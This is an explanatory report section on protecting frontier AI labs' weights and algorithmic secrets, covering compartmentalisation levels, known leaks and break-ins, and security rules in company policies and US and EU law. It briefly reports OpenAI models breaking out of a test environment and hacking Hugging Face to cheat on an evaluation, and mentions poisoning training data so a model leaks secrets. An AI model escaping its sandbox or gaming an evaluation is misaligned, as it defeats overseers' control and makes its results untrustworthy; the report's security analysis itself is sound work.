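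Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The RAND study cites an estimate that the compute needed for language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of roughly threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. They describe their estimate as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. After two years, the same chips could do the work of nine times as many at the lower rate and 36 times as many at the higher rate.

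Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 30,000 chips can do 10²⁶ operations in about three months.

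Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because companies need chips to discover methods as well as to train models. Someone who steals a method avoids paying for the experiments that led to it.

Some of the most valuable methods apply after a model's initial training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Kaplan uses them to show how much reinforcement learning can add. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some late-stage techniques are cheap enough for a small team to apply to an open-weight model. Leaks of these techniques would add most to the risk of misuse by people without a data centre.

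Other techniques are worth much less to a thief with little computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many techniques help only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A large Chinese developer would get most of the benefit, and a criminal group almost none. The same effect can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress, because a company that measures a technique after enlarging its training runs attributes to the technique some of the gain that came from using more chips.

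It also matters whether the best secrets are short ideas or large systems. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. That is well below the other estimates, but Patel and Han tested only small runs, initial training and published methods.

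If frontier companies' private progress also comes mostly from data, it may be harder to steal than Aschenbrenner feared. An employee can describe a new architecture in a short conversation, but the software that collects, filters and rewrites trillions of words may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

### Why a paragraph is harder to guard than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how attackers might obtain secret methods and which defences would stop them. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten responded in writing. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. Most participants specialised in security, including three in attacks that work through people, such as bribery. Only one was listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group knew more about espionage than about how security rules affect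 researchers' daily work.

The study lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain an algorithmic secret. It takes 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and adds six, mostly because people can see, hear and repeat a method. An attacker can draw the secret out of an employee in conversation, learn it from a former employee, read it over someone's shoulder, or watch and listen from inside or outside the building. The attacker might also corrupt a model's training data so that the model later leaks information it holds.

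The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the 44 routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about people leaking secrets, many without meaning any harm. For example, a researcher may reveal a secret in a conference talk because researchers are used to discussing their work.

Six properties determine how exposed a method is and how much a thief would want it:

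| Property | When theft is easier or more rewarding |
|---|---|
| Size | The method fits into a few sentences |
| Access | Many employees need it for their work |
| Medium | It exists in several forms, such as code, slides and people's memories |
| Observability | Outsiders can work it out from how the product behaves |
| Transferability | It works in other developers' models and on other chips |
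| Shelf life | Rivals will not find it, or something better, for a long time |

A method's value has little to do with how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is so simple at its core that workshop participants thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call. The most valuable model weights are at least very large files, which makes them easier to defend than an idea that can be spoken aloud.

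Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would need to protect a particular method from a particular attacker, but they take no position on which methods companies should keep secret. They do not estimate the damage from any theft, and they call it highly contested whether spreading general improvements in AI is good or bad for society. The study therefore supports the claim that secrets are hard to keep, but not the claim that companies should keep them.

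Dean's forecast indicates roughly how many people would have to stay silent. He assumed that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its methods in 2024 and could probably reproduce them from memory, and he expected about 2,000 in 2026. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have bought an important secret. He also assumed that 0.5% of those with access were passing secrets to the other side, roughly the rate he gives for the Manhattan Project, and that the share would peak at 1% in 2026. That would mean five people in 2024 and 20 in 2026, though both rates are guesses.

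An employee who changes jobs takes the same knowledge along without spying for anyone. If one in ten of those 1,000 people left each year, 100 people a year would carry recent methods out of the company. The company can take back their laptops and remind them of their contracts, but it can't make them forget what worked. (The next chapter covers trade-secret prosecutions.)

### Dividing a laboratory into compartments

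The experts agreed that the main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. At Dean's lower rate, each person has a 0.5% chance of being compromised. If 1,000 people know every secret, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is compromised and can give away everything. If the company instead splits these people into 20 groups of 50 that know only their own methods, each group has a 22% chance of containing a leaker, so the company loses about a fifth of its secrets on average. A foreign intelligence service would do better than this average because it would target the most valuable group.

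Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their levels with an imaginary company whose training recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. A researcher who selects training data needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data. The levels match the same five classes of attacker as those for weights:

| Level for secrets | How the company separates its secrets | How the researcher gets an answer |
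|---|---|---|
| SL1 | No separation, only ordinary security such as two-step login | She reads the whole recipe in the other team's files |
| SL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it, by custom | Her manager asks, and the other team's leader sends a summary |
| SL3 | Compartments have codenames, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | An authorised colleague writes a summary that omits the recipe, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert |
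| SL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and staff face strict travel rules | Two people approve the request, and the summary carries a mark that identifies the recipient |
| SL5 | Compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers, with no remote work and possibly housing on site | She does not know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on her request, and the answer arrives on a storage device under two people's control |

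The first two security levels impose little burden, and many AI companies may already meet them. SL3 resembles routine security at a defence contractor. A company would probably need the government's help to reach the top two levels. Experts who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be a heavy burden, and those who stressed the burden generally accepted that the danger was real. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it, and the study has no measurement of lost productivity to settle the question.

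Protecting methods probably hinders research more than protecting weights does. Most employees never need the weight file, but researchers use one another's methods all day, and good ideas often combine work from several teams. Even if strict secrecy slowed a company by only the 10% that Aschenbrenner was willing to accept, the company would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. The top American companies are at most about two months apart, so a company that adopted such rules alone could lose most of its lead within a year, even if nothing were stolen.

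AI coding assistants can make compartments harder to maintain. An assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another, so SL4 bans assistants that run on outside computers. But if AI does more of the research, compartments become easier to maintain because fewer people need to know the methods. Dean expected the leading company to cut the number of people with access to about 200 during 2027 and then to 100. If each person had a 0.5% chance of being compromised, there would still be a 39% chance that at least one of the 100 was. The AI systems that replaced the other researchers would also contain many of the secrets, so a thief could get the methods by stealing the weights. Protecting secrets at a given level therefore requires protecting the models as well.

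Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. When Anthropic redacted METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, METR could still publish its main conclusions, but for much of the evidence behind them, readers got only a description in a table. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the hidden information.

Companies sometimes decide that the public's interest in a fact outweighs the benefit of keeping it secret. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that disclosing the compute behind Claude would hurt the company competitively, but that the issue was too important for the secrecy to continue.

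### How soon rivals find the same method

The benefit of all this secrecy depends on how long rivals would take to discover the methods themselves. Suppose the leader's methods become three or six times as efficient each year, and its rivals find each improvement after a fixed delay. To match the leader, they need this many times as much compute:

| Delay before rivals find a method | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
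|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 |
| 4 years | 81 | About 1,300 |

If methods improve threefold to sixfold a year, a rival three months behind can make up for the leader's secrets by using 30% to 60% more compute. Aschenbrenner's hundredfold advantage requires a delay of about four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half years at the faster one.

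Someone with short timelines expects these numbers to get worse for rivals. If AI doubles the pace of the leader's research, threefold progress a year becomes ninefold. A rival that still takes a year to find each method then needs nine times the leader's compute instead of three. A leak would remove that disadvantage and also help the rival build the AI that finds the next method. McCandlish thinks progress may accelerate like this as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. But if rivals also have AI that can do research well, their delay will shrink because they will rediscover methods faster too.

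OpenAI's recent figures suggest that a company can improve quickly without outsiders noticing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the text-prediction error of OpenAI's models after initial training has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI did not publish the numbers until November. But it measured the error on its own code, and Radar Digital notes that progress on broader tests of ability did not speed up to match. The figures also do not separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, so they show that a hidden lead is possible but not that secret methods created one.

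People who expect gradual diffusion can cite AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models, which other developers approached or matched within months. But in both cases the first developer had announced what it had achieved, so the others knew what to look for.

In 2020 Kaplan and others published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the rule as a mistake that the field corrected only in 2022, when DeepMind published a better one with its Chinchilla model. For about two years, any company with enough chips could have tested the published rule and found the improvement, and some may have done so without disclosing it.

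The same essay attributes a huge gain to the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Much of the progress that people now want to protect therefore began with a published idea. This is good evidence that openness speeds up the field, but it doesn't show that today's secrets would spread as quickly if companies kept quiet about them.

Falling costs are less direct evidence. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes an even faster rate for reaching abilities that someone else has already demonstrated, although one commenter thinks its method overestimates the rate. By either estimate, followers soon need far fewer resources, but neither shows whether they rediscovered the leader's methods, read about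 them, copied the model's answers or, in Roodman's case, benefited from cheaper chips.

All such evidence probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Outsiders can measure how long rivals take to reproduce an announced breakthrough, but they do not know when a company discovered a method it never mentioned. The evidence also excludes methods that rivals have still not found.

If rivals do find most methods within months, secrecy mainly makes every company pay for the same experiments. It can also slow the spread of methods that make AI safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RAND's example of a technique worth stealing, made models better behaved and more useful. If its inventors had kept it secret, their competitors would have sold models that were worse at following people's intentions.

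The less compute a frontier model needs, the more a published or leaked method helps developers outside the few richest companies, which makes publishing riskier. Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would make algorithmic progress public while governments monitored every large cluster of chips. In the forum comment *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) argues that Kaplan's figures undermine this plan, because a frontier model may now need so little compute that someone could train one on unmonitored chips. Another commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the largest, such as Mythos.

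A company rarely knows how long a method will stay unique. It could restrict each new method to the people who need it, reserve the expensive protections for the few that seem powerful and hard to rediscover, and lift the restrictions when a competitor publishes the same idea.

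## The record of thefts, leaks and break-ins

The known cases fit the experts' view that methods are harder to guard than weights. Employees and hackers have repeatedly gained access to leading companies' methods, but nobody has publicly shown that a state stole the weights of a frontier model.

### Weights that got out

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and from then on anyone could download them. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who presumably got the files from an approved applicant.

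Smaller developers have lost models too. In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing and drawing, and its image models were soon circulating online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French AI company, posted an old prototype of a Mistral language model online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed within days that the model was Mistral's.

AI Frontiers mentions that researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. This exposed a weakness but didn't give anyone a usable copy, because part of a model can't run on its own.

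None of these models was the best of its time. Except at NovelAI, the weights seem to have got out through people the developer had allowed to use the model, rather than through a break-in.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The best-documented theft of methods was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Meanwhile he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own AI company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

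The files described the hardware and software Google uses in its data centres to train large models, and prosecutors said they included chip blueprints. Only someone able to pay for chips and data centres could use the files.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The judge upheld the trade-secret counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with a Chinese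 start-up investor. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

There is no public sign that Ding's company built a competitive supercomputer, but he had little time to try, since he resigned from Google around the end of 2023 and police arrested him in March 2024. The case is more worrying as a test of security, because a disorganised thief copied files for 11 months and was arrested only 22 months after his first upload. It also shows how hard it is to tell an ambitious employee from a state's agent. Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government and promised to help China catch up in computing power, but even that did not prove espionage.

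### Companies that accuse each other

Competitors mostly fight over methods when employees change jobs. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint because it described misconduct by the employees but none by OpenAI, and allowed xAI to file a revised one.

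Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused an engineer of taking about 14,000 files before he joined Uber. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, which gives a rough idea of what the secrets were worth. The dispute was between two Californian companies and did not affect the balance of power between countries.

Lawsuits are a poor measure of how often such thefts happen. A company sues when it can identify the person responsible, that person is within reach of a court, and it is willing to discuss its secrets in court. A theft by a foreign intelligence service meets none of these conditions.

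### Three intrusions at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models (The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). Executives told staff that April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. OpenAI did not inform law enforcement either (Paganini, *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach*, 2024). The public learned of the breach some 15 months later, when two people described it anonymously to the New York Times.

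OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign power. According to Digital Trends, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, had warned that Chinese intelligence might be able to breach the company's systems. OpenAI later fired him and said his warning was not the reason. The theft had no visible effect on the industry, but a competitor that used the stolen ideas would probably not have announced it.

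OpenAI confirmed another intrusion in May 2026. Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Confirms TanStack NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports that attackers tampered with a widely used software library, stole login details from two employees' devices and reached a limited part of the company's source code.

In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI's main internal code repository while taking part in the company's bug bounty programme. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that they needed less than 72 hours with the help of Anthropic's Claude models. They proposed one harmless change to the code as proof and told OpenAI, which fixed its flaw in about 14 hours. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates the break-in to June, but *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and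 Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes Hacktron's date of 25 July.

People familiar with the repository told the Wall Street Journal that it contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". A Chinese summary of the Journal's story, 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, says it did not contain model weights. Accounts differ on how much the researchers saw. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading source code. 张 writes that they read some files and stopped when they realised the contents might be sensitive. OpenAI found that they had read only a limited amount of information about the code and changes to it.

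OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a rival could have saved many millions of dollars with the contents of that repository. The break-in took three people three days, far less than the hundred people and a year that RAND allows for a routine state operation. One successful break-in doesn't prove that most attempts would work, and Hacktron's team had a version of Claude that Anthropic reserves for vetted security professionals. But 张 cites a security company's finding that criminals can buy access to similar accounts for as little as $800.

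AI agents have helped human hackers, and in 2026 they also broke into systems themselves. In the most notable case, OpenAI's models left a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

### The cases side by side

| Who did it | Weights | Methods | Access to accounts or models |
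|---|---|---|---|
| State | No publicly known case | No publicly proven case | Attempts on AI policy researchers' accounts (hackers linked to China, 2026) |
| Competitor | No publicly known case | xAI's claim against OpenAI (2025, denied) | Distillation campaigns by Chinese companies (alleged) |
| Insider or approved user | LLaMA (2023, presumed), Mistral (2024) | Ding at Google (2022–23), xAI's former engineer (alleged) | – |
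| Researcher | Parts of an OpenAI model | Hacktron at OpenAI (2026), reached but not taken | Hacktron, through employees' accounts |
| Unidentified hacker | NovelAI (2022) | OpenAI (2023 and May 2026) | Login details from two OpenAI employees (May 2026) |

The attempts to hack policy researchers are the clearest public sign of a state's interest. In *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the hackers used these identities to approach American experts and then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. AI companies expect worse attacks, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting former intelligence staff.

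The empty cells for states are less reassuring given how the other cases became public. The LLaMA leaker published the files, Hacktron wanted credit for its work, employees told a newspaper about the 2023 intrusion, and Ding advertised his plans to investors. An intelligence service that steals a model for its own use will try to avoid any such disclosure.

### What followed the LLaMA leak

The LLaMA leak is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because it made weights that their owner meant to restrict available to everyone. Within days a programmer had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Ten days after the leak, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model. They had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model. Many similar projects followed. In May 2023 a Google researcher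 argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over the people behind such projects.

Some people had predicted a flood of spam, fraud and harassment, and two US senators demanded an explanation from Meta. Nobody has publicly traced a major disaster to the leaked files. In July Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses, so the company evidently did not think the leak had been ruinous.

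The Llama leak is real evidence for the diffusion view, but we don't know what would have happened without the leak. Stanford and many other researchers could have got the weights from Meta anyway. Meta voluntarily released Llama 2 four and a half months later, so the leak mostly brought open access forward.

The LLaMA leak is a bad guide to the theft that people who expect AGI soon fear. GPT-4, a much stronger model, came out 11 days after the leak. Meta had already published LLaMA's architecture and described its training data, so the files revealed few secrets. Everyone got the model at once, so no country or company gained the advantage over others that a secret theft would give it.

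Above all, LLaMA could do very little AI research. If it made research 1% faster, then by the earlier calculation, four and a half months of early access added little more than a day of progress. METR's findings at Anthropic imply a research multiplier of about 1.8, at which the same head start would add 3.6 months.

### Why is there no known theft by a state?

Perhaps no state has stolen a frontier model yet, either because the defences held or because the most capable spies are waiting. Waiting makes the most sense if AGI is coming soon, and *AI 2027* depicts China doing this. Anyone who finds this plausible will take the lack of thefts so far as a sign that there is still time to improve security, not that security is unnecessary.

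A state may have stolen a frontier model's weights without the public knowing. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important American AI secrets, including weights. Gladstone had unusual access to the industry, but it was judging China's abilities and named no stolen model. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes a suspected breach of sensitive CIA and FBI networks, which makes Gladstone's judgement more believable, since an AI company is unlikely to be better defended than those agencies. But that breach was discovered and reached the newspapers even though the US had strong reasons to hide it, so such operations do not always stay secret.

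People who want urgent action because they expect AGI soon tend to find an undetected theft plausible, but such a theft would be awkward for part of their argument. If China had stolen leading American models in, say, 2024, its companies would still have been months behind in 2026 and, if Anthropic is right, still using thousands of fake accounts to query Claude. The theft would have changed little, as the diffusion view predicts. People who expect AGI soon can reply that the 2024 models hardly sped up research, so stealing them could not have shown what stealing a later model would do.

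The remaining possibility is that states could have stolen a model but did not bother, because their companies could download open weights, distil American models and copy published methods. This explanation is consistent with the view of people who expect gradual diffusion. It also fits the behaviour of the Chinese companies accused of distillation, though an intelligence agency may want things that a company does not.

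The weakness of this explanation is that a state may be able to steal a model with little effort. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports assessments that place OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's level 3. If those assessments are right, a leading cyber power might be able to steal a model with one of its many routine operations. A state would then refrain only if it valued the model less than some other target, or if it feared that discovery would make the next theft harder. But a state with that fear expects later models to be worth more, which is closer to the short-timelines view.

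Public cases can't show which of these explanations is right, because under any of them we would know of no theft by a state. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened if such thefts rarely become public. Someone might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a theft has happened. If one theft in ten becomes public, then out of 100 equally likely histories, 50 contain no theft, 45 contain a hidden one and 5 contain a public one. Ruling out those 5 lowers the estimate only to 47% (45 of 95). If nine thefts in ten became public, the estimate would fall to 9%. RAND's experts said that few of the top-level state operations they knew of had become public, which puts the estimate nearer to 47%.

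Even a complete list of past thefts would not settle the main dispute. The strongest evidence that a company's models greatly speed up its own research dates from the autumn of 2026. Almost any model that a state could have stolen and put to use by now is older than that, so these thefts can't show whether people with short timelines are right about the danger.

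## Company policies and laws that require lab security

Companies and legislators have had to write security rules without knowing how much a theft would matter, and the reasons they give show which arguments persuaded them. If they reserve the strongest protection for models that automate AI research, they are reasoning much as people with short timelines do. Reserving it for models that help make weapons is instead a response to the danger of misuse, which is the same whenever AGI arrives.

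The companies wrote their policies first. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Google DeepMind: more protection for an AI researcher than for a weapons expert

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends roughly SL2 on RAND's scale for a model that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and SL4 for one that could, at a comparable cost, do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

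Google's reason for this order is that a thief with enough compute could use an automated researcher to reach much more powerful models quickly. The order would be odd if Google were worried only about what a thief could do with the stolen model itself, since a weapons expert looks more dangerous than a programmer. Google applies this compounding argument for security to any dangerous actor, not just China.

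The rule takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 can accept it and put off expensive security work for years. But SL4 security takes a long time to build, so a company that expects its models to reach that level in 2027 has to start before the rule applies.

### Anthropic: from a promise to a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and for automated research.

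Anthropic's strongest models already fall under the lower weapons threshold, which concerns help for people with roughly an undergraduate science education. Anthropic protects them with ASL-3, a set of measures designed to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists measures that include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and hourly identity checks on staff with special cloud privileges. Anthropic's (2026) policy archive contains a 2024 plan to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders.

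In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed this protection to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. For the lower of its two AI research thresholds at the time, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself. Neither argument depends on when AGI arrives, and both led Anthropic to accept less protection against spies.

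A model reaches the higher weapons threshold when it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry at that point, and the same for automated research. For automated research, it also argues that fast progress could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power and bring on all the other dangers at once, a concern that fits the short-timelines view.

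A model can cross the automated research threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly in large part because of automation, and be likely to increase further. Doubling is demanding in Anthropic's example. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from compute and better algorithms together, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.

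In August Anthropic thought it had not crossed the threshold. AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, according to a story carried by Webull. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year, mostly because of AI, which comes close to meeting the second definition. But METR compared one year with the previous one, while Anthropic compares current progress with its fastest pace over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Since July, the definition has also excluded cases where AI contributes a lot but other factors slow down enough to keep the overall pace constant.

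Anthropic would no longer be obliged to reach SL4 if it crossed the threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and to protect models with the most advanced AI research abilities against theft by states. Version 3, from February 2026, made state-level protection a recommendation for the industry instead. Anthropic now promises to complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also promises to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. Its roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for progress on the records.

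Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google made a related point in early 2025, writing that such protections achieve much less if only some developers adopt them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the change as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one.

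Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has an automated researcher and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risks, including those from theft, are contained. This condition may never be met, because the leading American companies are so close in capability. If all the competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic promises to match them.

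The policy also says that developers under a credible safety regime do not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If China joined such a regime, the recommended defences could be weaker. Aschenbrenner would not accept this, because he feared losing the American lead even to a careful rival. Anthropic's SL4 recommendation is mainly meant to keep powerful models away from people who would use them without safeguards.

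### OpenAI: hacking came first

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A "High" rating in any of them requires stronger security. For self-improvement, "High" means that the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. "Critical" means that the AI can improve itself, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI says it tracks self-improvement because new abilities might appear faster than people can oversee them.

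According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical rating. The framework said only that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI found that its unreleased Astra model might warrant a Critical rating for hacking. It announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating because, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

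OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the new measures: Astra's abilities and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually would accept both reasons. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of its framework. The largest tightening of security that OpenAI announced in 2026 was therefore a response to what a model could already do to computer networks, and did not depend on a forecast of AGI.

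### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders.

The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company would comply if it had the protections it described, whether those were SL2 or SL4. If a company breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.02% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

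SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to an incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Its examples are a model that gives expert help with weapons, one that commits cyberattacks or other crimes without supervision, and one that escapes its developer's control. None of these depends on when AGI arrives or who is ahead in developing it.

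Under the rules on reporting incidents, a developer must report the theft of weights if it results in death or injury. That provision would not require a report if a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and used it only for research, although people who expect AGI soon fear this kind of theft most.

SB 53's compute threshold may also exclude some models that advanced the frontier. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. The law does require a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027.

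New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 called for protection against misuse and unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors". The amended act closely follows California's approach and uses the same revenue threshold, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

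CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish such frameworks. As a result, each company writes much of its own legal standard. For example, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices meet the California law and the European code. The document lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people as protections for unreleased weights. Anthropic likewise keeps a separate document for SB 53, so the state cannot necessarily enforce the more ambitious goals in the company's main policy.

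### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the Act probably covers many models that SB 53 misses. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

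Companies that sign the code must state which attackers they intend to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders. Companies must also consider any other attackers they expect, but they decide whether those include foreign governments. The code is much more specific about methods than SB 53. For unreleased models, it calls for a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks on people who could get access, and barriers to stop a model from copying itself out.

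The code requires security mainly because of the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk but does not require a higher level of security for it. A company must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

A model is exempt from the security duties if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The duties also end when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. This fits the diffusion view well, because the duties last only as long as a thief could gain something from the weights that is not already publicly available.

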